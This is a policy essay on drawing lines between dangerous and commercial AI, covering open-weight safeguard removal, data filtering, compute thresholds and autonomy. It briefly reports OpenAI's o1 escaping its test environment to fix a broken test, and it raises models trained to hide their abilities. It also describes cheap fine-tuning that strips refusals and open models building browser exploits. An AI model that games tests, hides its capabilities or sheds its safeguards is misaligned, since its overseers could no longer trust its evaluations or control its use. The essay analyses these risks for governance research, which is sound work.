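Removing refusals is the cheapest change. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper that opposes restrictions on open models, cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model for less than 20 cents. The model was closed, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through a paid service. The same attack worked on an open model. Both models are now several generations old. A company can monitor fine-tuning done through its own service, but nobody can monitor what users do with a downloaded copy.

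Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them laborious. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Some open models need hardly any modification to become dangerous. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely impeded hacking tests of two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Decoder reports similar results for Kimi K3, which helped with attacks without objecting.

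An open model's danger therefore depends mainly on what it can do without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced actor could make from it. They also want an open model to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops the GLM models, so this advice would make its own releases harder.

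### Adding skill by fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in hacking.

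The researchers compared the modified versions of gpt-oss with three open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its High threshold. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. In biology, further training produced a model that scored one point better than o3 on one internal test and worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser.

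The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. It usually failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and training on 264 hacking puzzles did not fix those weaknesses.

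OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Other weaknesses worked in OpenAI's favour, because the training data were limited, the tools were basic, and nobody tried restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

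By a rough calculation, the attacker's budget was generous. The smallest budget in the assumed range, $1 million, buys about 5 × 10²³ operations if a chip costs $2.50 an hour and averages a third of its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is about a tenth of the 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates it took to train gpt-oss-120b. A state with uranium enriched to 20% also has about a tenth of the work left, and it knows that finishing will produce weapons-grade material. An attacker who uses the same share of computing for fine-tuning can't be sure of the result, because no formula relates the amount of fine-tuning to the ability it produces.

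The result is also specific to its date, because gpt-oss lacked general competence, which has risen with each generation since. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach High, and that a series of releases could reach that level without any single one standing out. No comparable study of a 2026 model seems to exist. Tse and colleagues still used the gpt-oss study as their example when they recommended worst-case tests in November 2026.

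### Getting more from the same weights

Wallace and colleagues also tried to improve gpt-oss's performance without changing its aims or knowledge. Having many copies answer a biology question and taking the most common answer did not help. In hacking, letting the model choose the best of several next moves improved results only slightly. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to reach a 75% success rate. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

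AISI's tests with higher token limits showed that models of 2026 gain much more from extra spending. Open models also make each attempt cheaper. AISI calculates that, at list prices, one long attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the others, but 70 attempts with it cost about as much as one with Opus.

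The cost of a finished attack has also fallen within reach of small groups. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its code before the update reaches users, so a skilled reader can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and produced a working attack each time for roughly $1,000.

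These gains complicate model inspection because they come from software and spending. An inspector could approve a model's weights in January, and by June the same weights could be part of a much more dangerous system.

### Models that never learned the dangerous part

Safety training teaches a model not to reveal dangerous information. A developer can instead try to keep that information out of the model from the start, and this approach has produced the best evidence so far that a commercial model can differ in kind from a dangerous one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch that differed only in their training data. Some used a full collection of text, and others used the same collection with documents on dual-use biology removed. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

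The filter searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list, then used a small AI classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the total.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and they scored no better than chance on one form of the test. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

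The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text could also accidentally remove those safeguards, but it did not undo the effect of filtering.

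The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run it could run it for longer at little extra cost. They expect getting good data to be the main obstacle, since the harmless stand-in data they used, together with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000. Dangerous data would be harder to assemble.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information at run time. The filtered models answered the biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after training made the models resist such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who used both fine-tuning and supplied text. This weakness matters less if the information is easy to find, since a person could look it up without the model, and more if the model can combine scattered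 sources that its user could not.

The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so nobody knows how well the result carries over to a frontier model that reasons at length and uses tools. Results also depend on how the filtering is done. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as the similar o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced. Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other work that filtering can remove a whole scientific field, but not a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. It is an open question whether filtering can remove knowledge of how to attack computer systems while keeping knowledge of how to defend them, but this seems unlikely because both depend on understanding how software breaks.

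Filtering would therefore be better suited to drawing a line in biology than in hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could sell a model that lacks the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a separate database for trusted users. Other researchers have trained models with selected abilities in separate modules, which the developer can withhold at release, although Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale. In both designs, ordinary customers would lack the sensitive knowledge or abilities, much as the owner of reactor fuel lacks the further enrichment needed for a weapon.

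### The lag as a clock

Somebody who cannot convert today's commercial models can wait for better ones. The most capable models have been closed, and open models have followed some months behind. Epoch and AISI have both measured this delay as the time between the best closed models reaching a level of capability and an open model matching it.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
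| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI says the gap in hacking is narrowing, but Epoch's later figure is at the top of AISI's range. The two organisations use different tests, so their numbers do not show whether the gap is narrowing or widening. The numbers also depend on the method. Epoch's average gap in May was 8 points on its index, which is closer to six months of progress at the recent rate of 15 points a year.

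A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its figures cannot be used to predict whether open models will make jumps like the recent ones by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

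When a closed model first reaches a dangerous level, its developer can decide who uses the ability and watch how they use it until an open model catches up. After that, anyone with enough computing power can use it without filters. AISI calls the lag preparation time, because defenders with access to the closed models can use it to find and repair weaknesses. By one measure, restricting Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave defenders a short interval, since Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones by July, though only once. If the hacking lag stays between four and seven months, open models would match the GPT-6 Astra of September 2026 between January and April 2027.

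Breakout time shortens only through a state's own work. With open-weight models, the equivalent time can shorten without any decision by the people who will eventually misuse them, so a government monitoring those people would see no sign of the change. The pace does depend on a handful of developers, who could delay releasing their weights or keep them private. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, letting vetted security partners test it before wider access and publishing the weights last. But a developer cannot take back published weights, and the model whose Firefox attacks Epoch priced at $1,000 had been through this same process.

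Even computing power becomes less of an obstacle over time. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation may help trailing developers keep up. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. Those answers draw on the teacher's expensive training, so the student can acquire some of the teacher's ability for much less than the teacher cost. Companies distill their own models to produce cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a company's model through an ordinary account, which is why Anthropic uses filters to detect it.

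A model trained by distillation learns from another model's answers, so it can pick up only what those answers reveal. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking in the joint British and American tests but was far behind the leading American models at building attacks, and The Decoder reports distillation as a possible reason. If the public versions of the American models refuse most hacking requests, their answers would pass on general skill but little about attacks. That would fit the lags, which Epoch puts at four months for general ability and six to seven for hacking. But the lagging models could just as well have had less computing power or less security data, and the lags alone don't show which explanation is right.

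Distillation can also make a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues describe a small experiment in which other researchers distilled models on filtered data, so that the student models learned from the teacher model without picking up its unwanted abilities. Those researchers tested only very small models, with up to 500 million weights, and used at most 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Distillation bypasses controls on a model's weights because it doesn't require transferring them. An inspector would have to look for evidence in the teacher model's usage logs, where distillation may look like heavy use by an ordinary customer. If the developer of the student model uses an open model as the teacher and runs it on their own computers, no outside party has logs.

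### Breakout time without a material

Turning reactor fuel into weapons-grade uranium still takes nearly a third of the total separative work, but the comparable share for an AI model can be much smaller. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, training used 550 billion tokens, and an attack using about 0.06% as many defeated older safeguards. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so the share would be smaller still for them. An open model that already has the dangerous ability and only refuses to use it needs almost no further work.

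A 17-hour fine-tuning run would be over long before an inspector on the IAEA's one-month timetable could notice it. Two chips are also far too few to show up in electricity use or satellite images, whereas inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium and detect its radiation. An altered model's file is the same size as the original, and its owner can keep the original to show inspectors.

The ease of copying a converted model matters more than the speed of converting it. Each uranium bomb needs its own enriched uranium, which a state has to produce or obtain, but once one team has converted a model, everyone who receives the file has the converted version. Engineers can also dilute highly enriched uranium back into reactor fuel, as the United States and Russia have done with material from dismantled weapons, but nobody can recall every copy of a published model. An inspector would have to prevent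 the first conversion anywhere, because after that there is no stock to measure or remove.

Filtering helps only where the missing knowledge is scarce. The attacker then needs expert data, which takes time and money to produce but can also be copied. The step most like enrichment comes earlier, when a developer trains the general model, which the attacker in OpenAI's study could not have done.

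## Can training compute mark the line?

Training a general model is the one step towards a dangerous AI system that still needs industrial equipment, so several governments have based their rules for advanced AI on training compute. This single number is the closest thing AI has to uranium's enrichment percentage. But it measures the effort put into a model and is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. A threshold set in computing operations works only if the same number of operations keeps producing the same ability.

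### Why regulators like the number

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends compute as the best measure available before a model's release. Larger training runs have consistently made models better at predicting text, and a developer can estimate the size of a run while planning it. In principle, outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the model.

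Engineers calculate training compute in two ways. The first multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six, the approximate number of operations each weight takes per token. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The second multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That would be too imprecise for measuring uranium enrichment, but legal compute thresholds are usually at least ten times apart, so the difference seldom changes which side of a threshold a model is on.

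Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. If chips average a third of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,900 chips three months and costs about $20 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time needs 39,000 chips and, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its servers and cooling, more than 50 megawatts of electricity. Sastry and colleagues add that suppliers can refuse to sell chips to someone, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy, and that a few companies dominate advanced chip production.

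Training compute still differs from enrichment because an inspector can measure enrichment from a sample alone, while a model's file contains no record of the operations used to produce its weights. Compute is therefore closer to separative work than to enrichment. A fixed formula relates separative work to enrichment, but nobody has one that relates training compute to a model's ability, and the ability gained per operation rises every year.

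### What the laws require above the line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Gupta and Reddie point out in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that the order justified this line by the risk of cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but defined it by training compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two American states and South Korea have since adopted the same number.

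| Rule | Line (operations) | Main duties above the line | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, if the model can generate language | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and attack | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
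| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, with further duties for the largest companies | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
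| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

None of these rules bans a model for being above the line. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The July 2026 amendments to the Act left this unchanged, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities do not create a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also put a model below the line into the same category.

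The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany have pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Erben and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

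The compute threshold is now backed by enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with fewer operations. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today. Two years later, a developer could match it with a ninth as many operations (about 1.1 × 10²⁴) if algorithms improve threefold each year, or a thirty-sixth as many (about 2.8 × 10²³) if they improve sixfold. The table also gives the number of chips needed for a three-month run, assuming the same chip speed as before.

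| Improvement per year | Operations needed after two years | Chips for a three-month run | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 430 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 110 | 1.3 years |

Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress well. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of 231 language models, on which Erben and colleagues draw, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The plausible range was five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Over two years, those rates would cut the requirement by a factor of 3 to 28. The analysis measured how well models predict text and covered models only up to 2023, so it missed most of the gains from newer training methods. The recent rate could therefore be higher. Experiments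 that isolate the effect of algorithms would help, but Erben and colleagues call them prohibitively expensive.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about half as many operations as the EU's line, yet a fine-tuned version scored about the same as o3 on external biology tests. Most estimates put GPT-4, a much weaker model released two and a half years earlier, above the line.

Meanwhile, commercial products are using more training compute. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, raising a threshold tenfold keeps the leading products below it for only 17 to 20 months. A regulator would have to keep raising the threshold so that it stays above ordinary products, but keep lowering it to mark a constant level of ability. Erben and colleagues leave open which of these the EU wants. The two aims don't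 conflict for uranium, because weapons-grade material takes as much separative work as it did in 1945 and power stations have no reason to use more highly enriched fuel every year.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

Training compute tracked ability best when nearly all of it went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B took only about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after pre-training, mainly to improve its reasoning.

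Models trained this way work through a problem at length before they answer, so they use more compute each time someone asks a hard question. A threshold on training compute does not count that use. The owner of such a model can make it more capable after release by letting it think for longer, as AISI found when it raised the token limits in its hacking tests.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 had relied on an unusually large pre-training run, whereas OpenAI got more out of reinforcement learning for GPT-5. OpenAI has not published either figure, but if Epoch is right, a compute threshold set between them would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which was clearly the stronger model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more compute again, so the drop may have been temporary.

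Small models have gained from better training too. Developers once needed a model with about 34 billion weights to score 80% on a standard test of school mathematics. Erben and colleagues cite researchers who raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion weights from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2% of its original training compute. Small models are still less flexible than large ones across subjects, and Erben and colleagues conclude that enough pre-training is necessary. That suggests a minimum, somewhat like the 6% enrichment below which uranium cannot explode. But nobody knows what the minimum is for a dangerous ability, and the mathematics result suggests that it can change.

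Training compute also does not reliably predict a model's performance on any particular task, though it correlates with average performance over many tasks. A regulator worried about attacks on power grids needs to know how well a model performs the few tasks involved.

The new methods make training compute harder to define. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting the practice games makes its total more than 500 times larger. Erben and colleagues would count them because the games were useful only for training that program. They would not count the compute other models used to generate text that any developer could reuse, so a company that distils a rival's model would not have to count the rival's training. They would also not require developers to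 track in detail steps that together make up less than 20% of the total. That is reasonable for measuring size, but the training that gave R1 its reasoning made up about 20% of its total.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four other ways a developer could stay under a line, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute at run time. California's law partly blocks the first, because it counts compute from the original training run as well as from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

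### Large models and dangerous ones

Even an exact measure of training compute would not separate dangerous models from commercial ones. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share their weights, so they fall on the same side of any compute threshold. Removing an open model's refusals also hardly changes its total training compute.

Flagship commercial models are above the thresholds. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released for public download in 2024, took nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It is less certain that flagships exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶, because developers rarely publish their figures and a flagship can take less compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did. But at the growth rate that Erben and colleagues report, a developer that reached 10²⁵ in early 2023 would have reached 10²⁶ by the end of 2024. The companies that fall short are mostly those with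 less money. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses California's threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer, and outside estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below it.

A compute threshold therefore doesn't separate dangerous AI from commercial AI, because a company that gave up every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would lose its main product. Proposed treaty caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), and a cap at the lower end would forbid models that people already use every day. A compute threshold also misses some small specialised models, such as those for biology or for recognising military targets.

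Gupta and Reddie think the compute threshold has distorted American policy. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that used chip performance and training compute to control exports of advanced chips and model weights. Within four months, under a new administration, the department announced it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie argue that the framework was easy to rescind because officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so the debate focused on industrial competitiveness rather than on whether particular uses were dangerous. They would define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated ability, and measure it with regularly updated tests, although such tests have the same difficulties AISI had with its simulated networks.

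The uranium limit was also negotiable, but when the United States restored it after about twenty years, it still covered the same material. A compute limit restored after twenty years would cover a different set of models.

### The threshold as a filter

Many supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these objections and want to use a threshold only to decide which models deserve closer testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that a compute threshold, if regulators use one at all, may work best as a cheap first filter. Erben and colleagues would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A mistake does much less harm with a filter than with a ban. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing but can still sell it.

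Training compute works reasonably well as a filter for now. The general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic have rated as dangerous come from companies that train at the largest scale, so a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would probably have selected nearly all of them. A compute threshold can also give regulators early notice. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify regulators when they settle a run's computing budget, typically three to four weeks before training begins. Inspectors would have no model to test at that point, but they could prepare.

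The EU has begun to use its powers in this selective way. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. That is close to the number Erben and colleagues had in mind, although the Commission appears to have chosen by capability rather than by the 10²⁵ threshold alone.

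*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for training thresholds to remain effective. Developers must need large, monitored clusters of chips to train advanced models, and any model that can be trained below the threshold must stay harmless. Better algorithms threaten the second condition. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many smaller sites, threatens the first, because each site could be small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower their permitted size, but a lower limit would mean monitoring many more ordinary computer users. They could also ask internet providers to look for the data traffic that distributed training produces, although a competent developer might disguise it.

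The filter also depends on developers reporting their compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators rely on developers' figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, requiring both methods of calculation and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. The developer of such a model might have hidden part of its training or found a better algorithm, and a regulator would have to look inside the company to find out which.

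A rival state, unlike a domestic regulator, cannot demand access to a model by law. It might still treat a very large training run as a warning sign, as Daley proposes. But it would need to test the resulting model to learn whether it was dangerous, and the developer could have trained the model to hide what it can do.

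## Can autonomy mark the line?

The same amount of training compute can produce a chatbot or a system that breaks into networks unaided, so some writers would draw the line by what a system does on its own. In their view, an AI that answers questions is a tool, and the worst danger begins when a capable AI pursues goals with little human direction. The bill by Sanders and Casar partly reflects this view, since it would forbid systems that evade shutdown commands.

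### Where three properties meet

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, separates three properties that people often treat as one when they discuss human-level AI. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle or learn, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre is a physicist who works with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He thinks people can manage systems with one or two of these properties, but that the risk becomes acute when all three are high, a combination he says only humans have had so far.

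An international group of more than 100 scientists, company researchers and officials met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research, and in 2026 it adopted Aguirre's diagram of the three properties. Max Tegmark, from the same institute as Aguirre, sat on the group's steering committee, so its support is not fully independent of Aguirre's essay. But the committee also included senior Chinese scientists, which matters for any idea that both powers would have to accept.

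The table applies the scheme to five systems, using examples from Aguirre and the Singapore group. The last column gives the condition Aguirre would require before anyone trained such a system.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Condition before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low | None |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High | None |
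| Self-driving car that outperforms human drivers | High | Low | High | Registration with a national authority |
| GPT-4 used as a chatbot | Low | High | Low | None |
| General agent at expert level | High | High | High | Government approval of a safety and security plan |

The scheme works best for self-driving cars. A self-driving car acts alone at high speed and could kill people, but it can only drive, so the Singapore group sees almost no risk of people losing control of it.

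The scheme sorts systems mainly by that risk and covers deliberate misuse less fully. Aguirre, who treats misuse separately, notes that someone with enough money could try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but would struggle to find a team and persuade it to commit an obvious crime. A capable, obedient AI removes that obstacle even if it only answers questions. Obedience also doesn't reassure a rival state, which may fear an agent more if it reliably does what its government wants.

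Chatbots are the hardest case for a line based on autonomy. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it acts alone through many steps, or "can easily be made to perform" such tasks. He lists GPT-4 as falling short, which was reasonable for a model that could do only skilled tasks that take a person a few minutes. The best models of 2026 can handle tasks that take a person many hours. They meet his definition even when people use them through a plain chat window, because a customer with ordinary programming access can set them to work alone. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His definition therefore puts the leading commercial models in the same category as the agents people make from them.

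### Designs meant to stay outside

Some researchers want to build powerful AI that has no goals of its own. The best-developed design is "Scientist AI", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes as a system that explains the world without acting in it. It is meant to help human scientists, check the actions that riskier AI agents propose, and assist research on safer AI.

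*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version built around a model called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training differs from a chatbot's in two ways. First, the developers label most text as a claim that somebody made, so that the Predictor learns to explain why people say things rather than picking up their aims by imitation. Second, training never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. The researchers argue that such rewards are what teach a model to steer events.

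Ordinary software around the Predictor carries out any actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of software that proposes to install a patch. The Predictor would first estimate the probability *p* of a specified harm if the software installed the patch and if it did not. A guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the action if installing the patch would raise the log-odds by more than a threshold. If the patch raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it.

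Bengio and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm behind this guardrail. They argue that such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which nothing in its training rewards. But they have not provided a finished method for labelling the text, and the proof assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among possible Predictors.

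The design has a more basic limit as a way to separate dangerous AI from commercial AI. The guarantee covers goals that arise inside the Predictor but not misuse by people. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that somebody could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. They want technical guardrails, security and law to prevent this, but a state with its own copy could switch off the guardrails.

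Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" model would reach broad ability by combining many narrow systems. Aguirre favours this sort of design because people could monitor the connections between the parts, and no single part would be close to a general agent. A limit on generality would have to apply to the whole combination, since each part would meet it on its own. Drexler did not claim that this design would remove the danger. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that his model assumes that concerns about agents are important.

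### The old argument that tools lose to agents

The tool idea goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who used Google Maps to explain it in the early 2010s. A tool and an agent both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool displays the result for a person to consider, while the agent carries it out. Google Maps suggests a route, and somebody else does the driving. Karnofsky expected that advanced AI could work the same way and would be very useful and much safer.

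*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a much-discussed essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives two reasons why people would not stop there. One is economic. Customers want to arrive without driving, and directions are only a substitute for that. A person who must approve every step also slows the whole process, and this matters more as the machine improves. Suppose a machine takes 54 minutes to do a job and a person takes six minutes to check it. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 11.4 minutes, and the check takes up more than half of that. Removing the person would then more than double output, compared with a gain of about 11% before.

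Gwern's other reason is that agents should be more capable than tools. A system that can choose what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to compute should learn and reason better than one that cannot. An agent can also refrain from acting, so it should always be able to match a tool.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best plan would probably recommend using itself as an agent, because as an agent it would be one of its owner's most effective resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training models for harder tasks tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not developers want this. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

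The economic argument has held up well. In an interview reported in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre could still describe most AI systems as tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something". OpenAI now sells assistants that keep running and handle email.

The argument about ability is only half right so far. Reinforcement learning on difficult problems has greatly improved recent models, and many now control how long they work on a question. But these gains build on pre-training, during which a model takes no actions, so the tool is a real stage in making an agent. That stage still offers limited protection, because a model trained only to predict text has learned from many descriptions of people pursuing goals. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent with no other training.

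### How a model becomes an agent

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software treats some of that text as instructions. Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. A program sends the model a customer's email, a list of available tools and an instruction to choose the next step. The model writes a request to search the order database. The program runs the search, adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. The model then writes a request to refund £40, and the program checks whether the agent has permission to refund that much. This continues until the model writes that the job is done or the program reaches a limit.

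| Part | What it contributes | Where it is | Time needed to add or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Asks the model for the next step, carries it out and reports back | Ordinary software | Minutes |
| Tools | Connect the model to a browser, a command line or a payment system | Ordinary software | Minutes for common tools |
| Memory | Stores notes that the model can read later | Files or a database | Minutes |
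| Permissions | Determine which accounts, machines and money the agent can use, and which steps need approval | Settings | Minutes |
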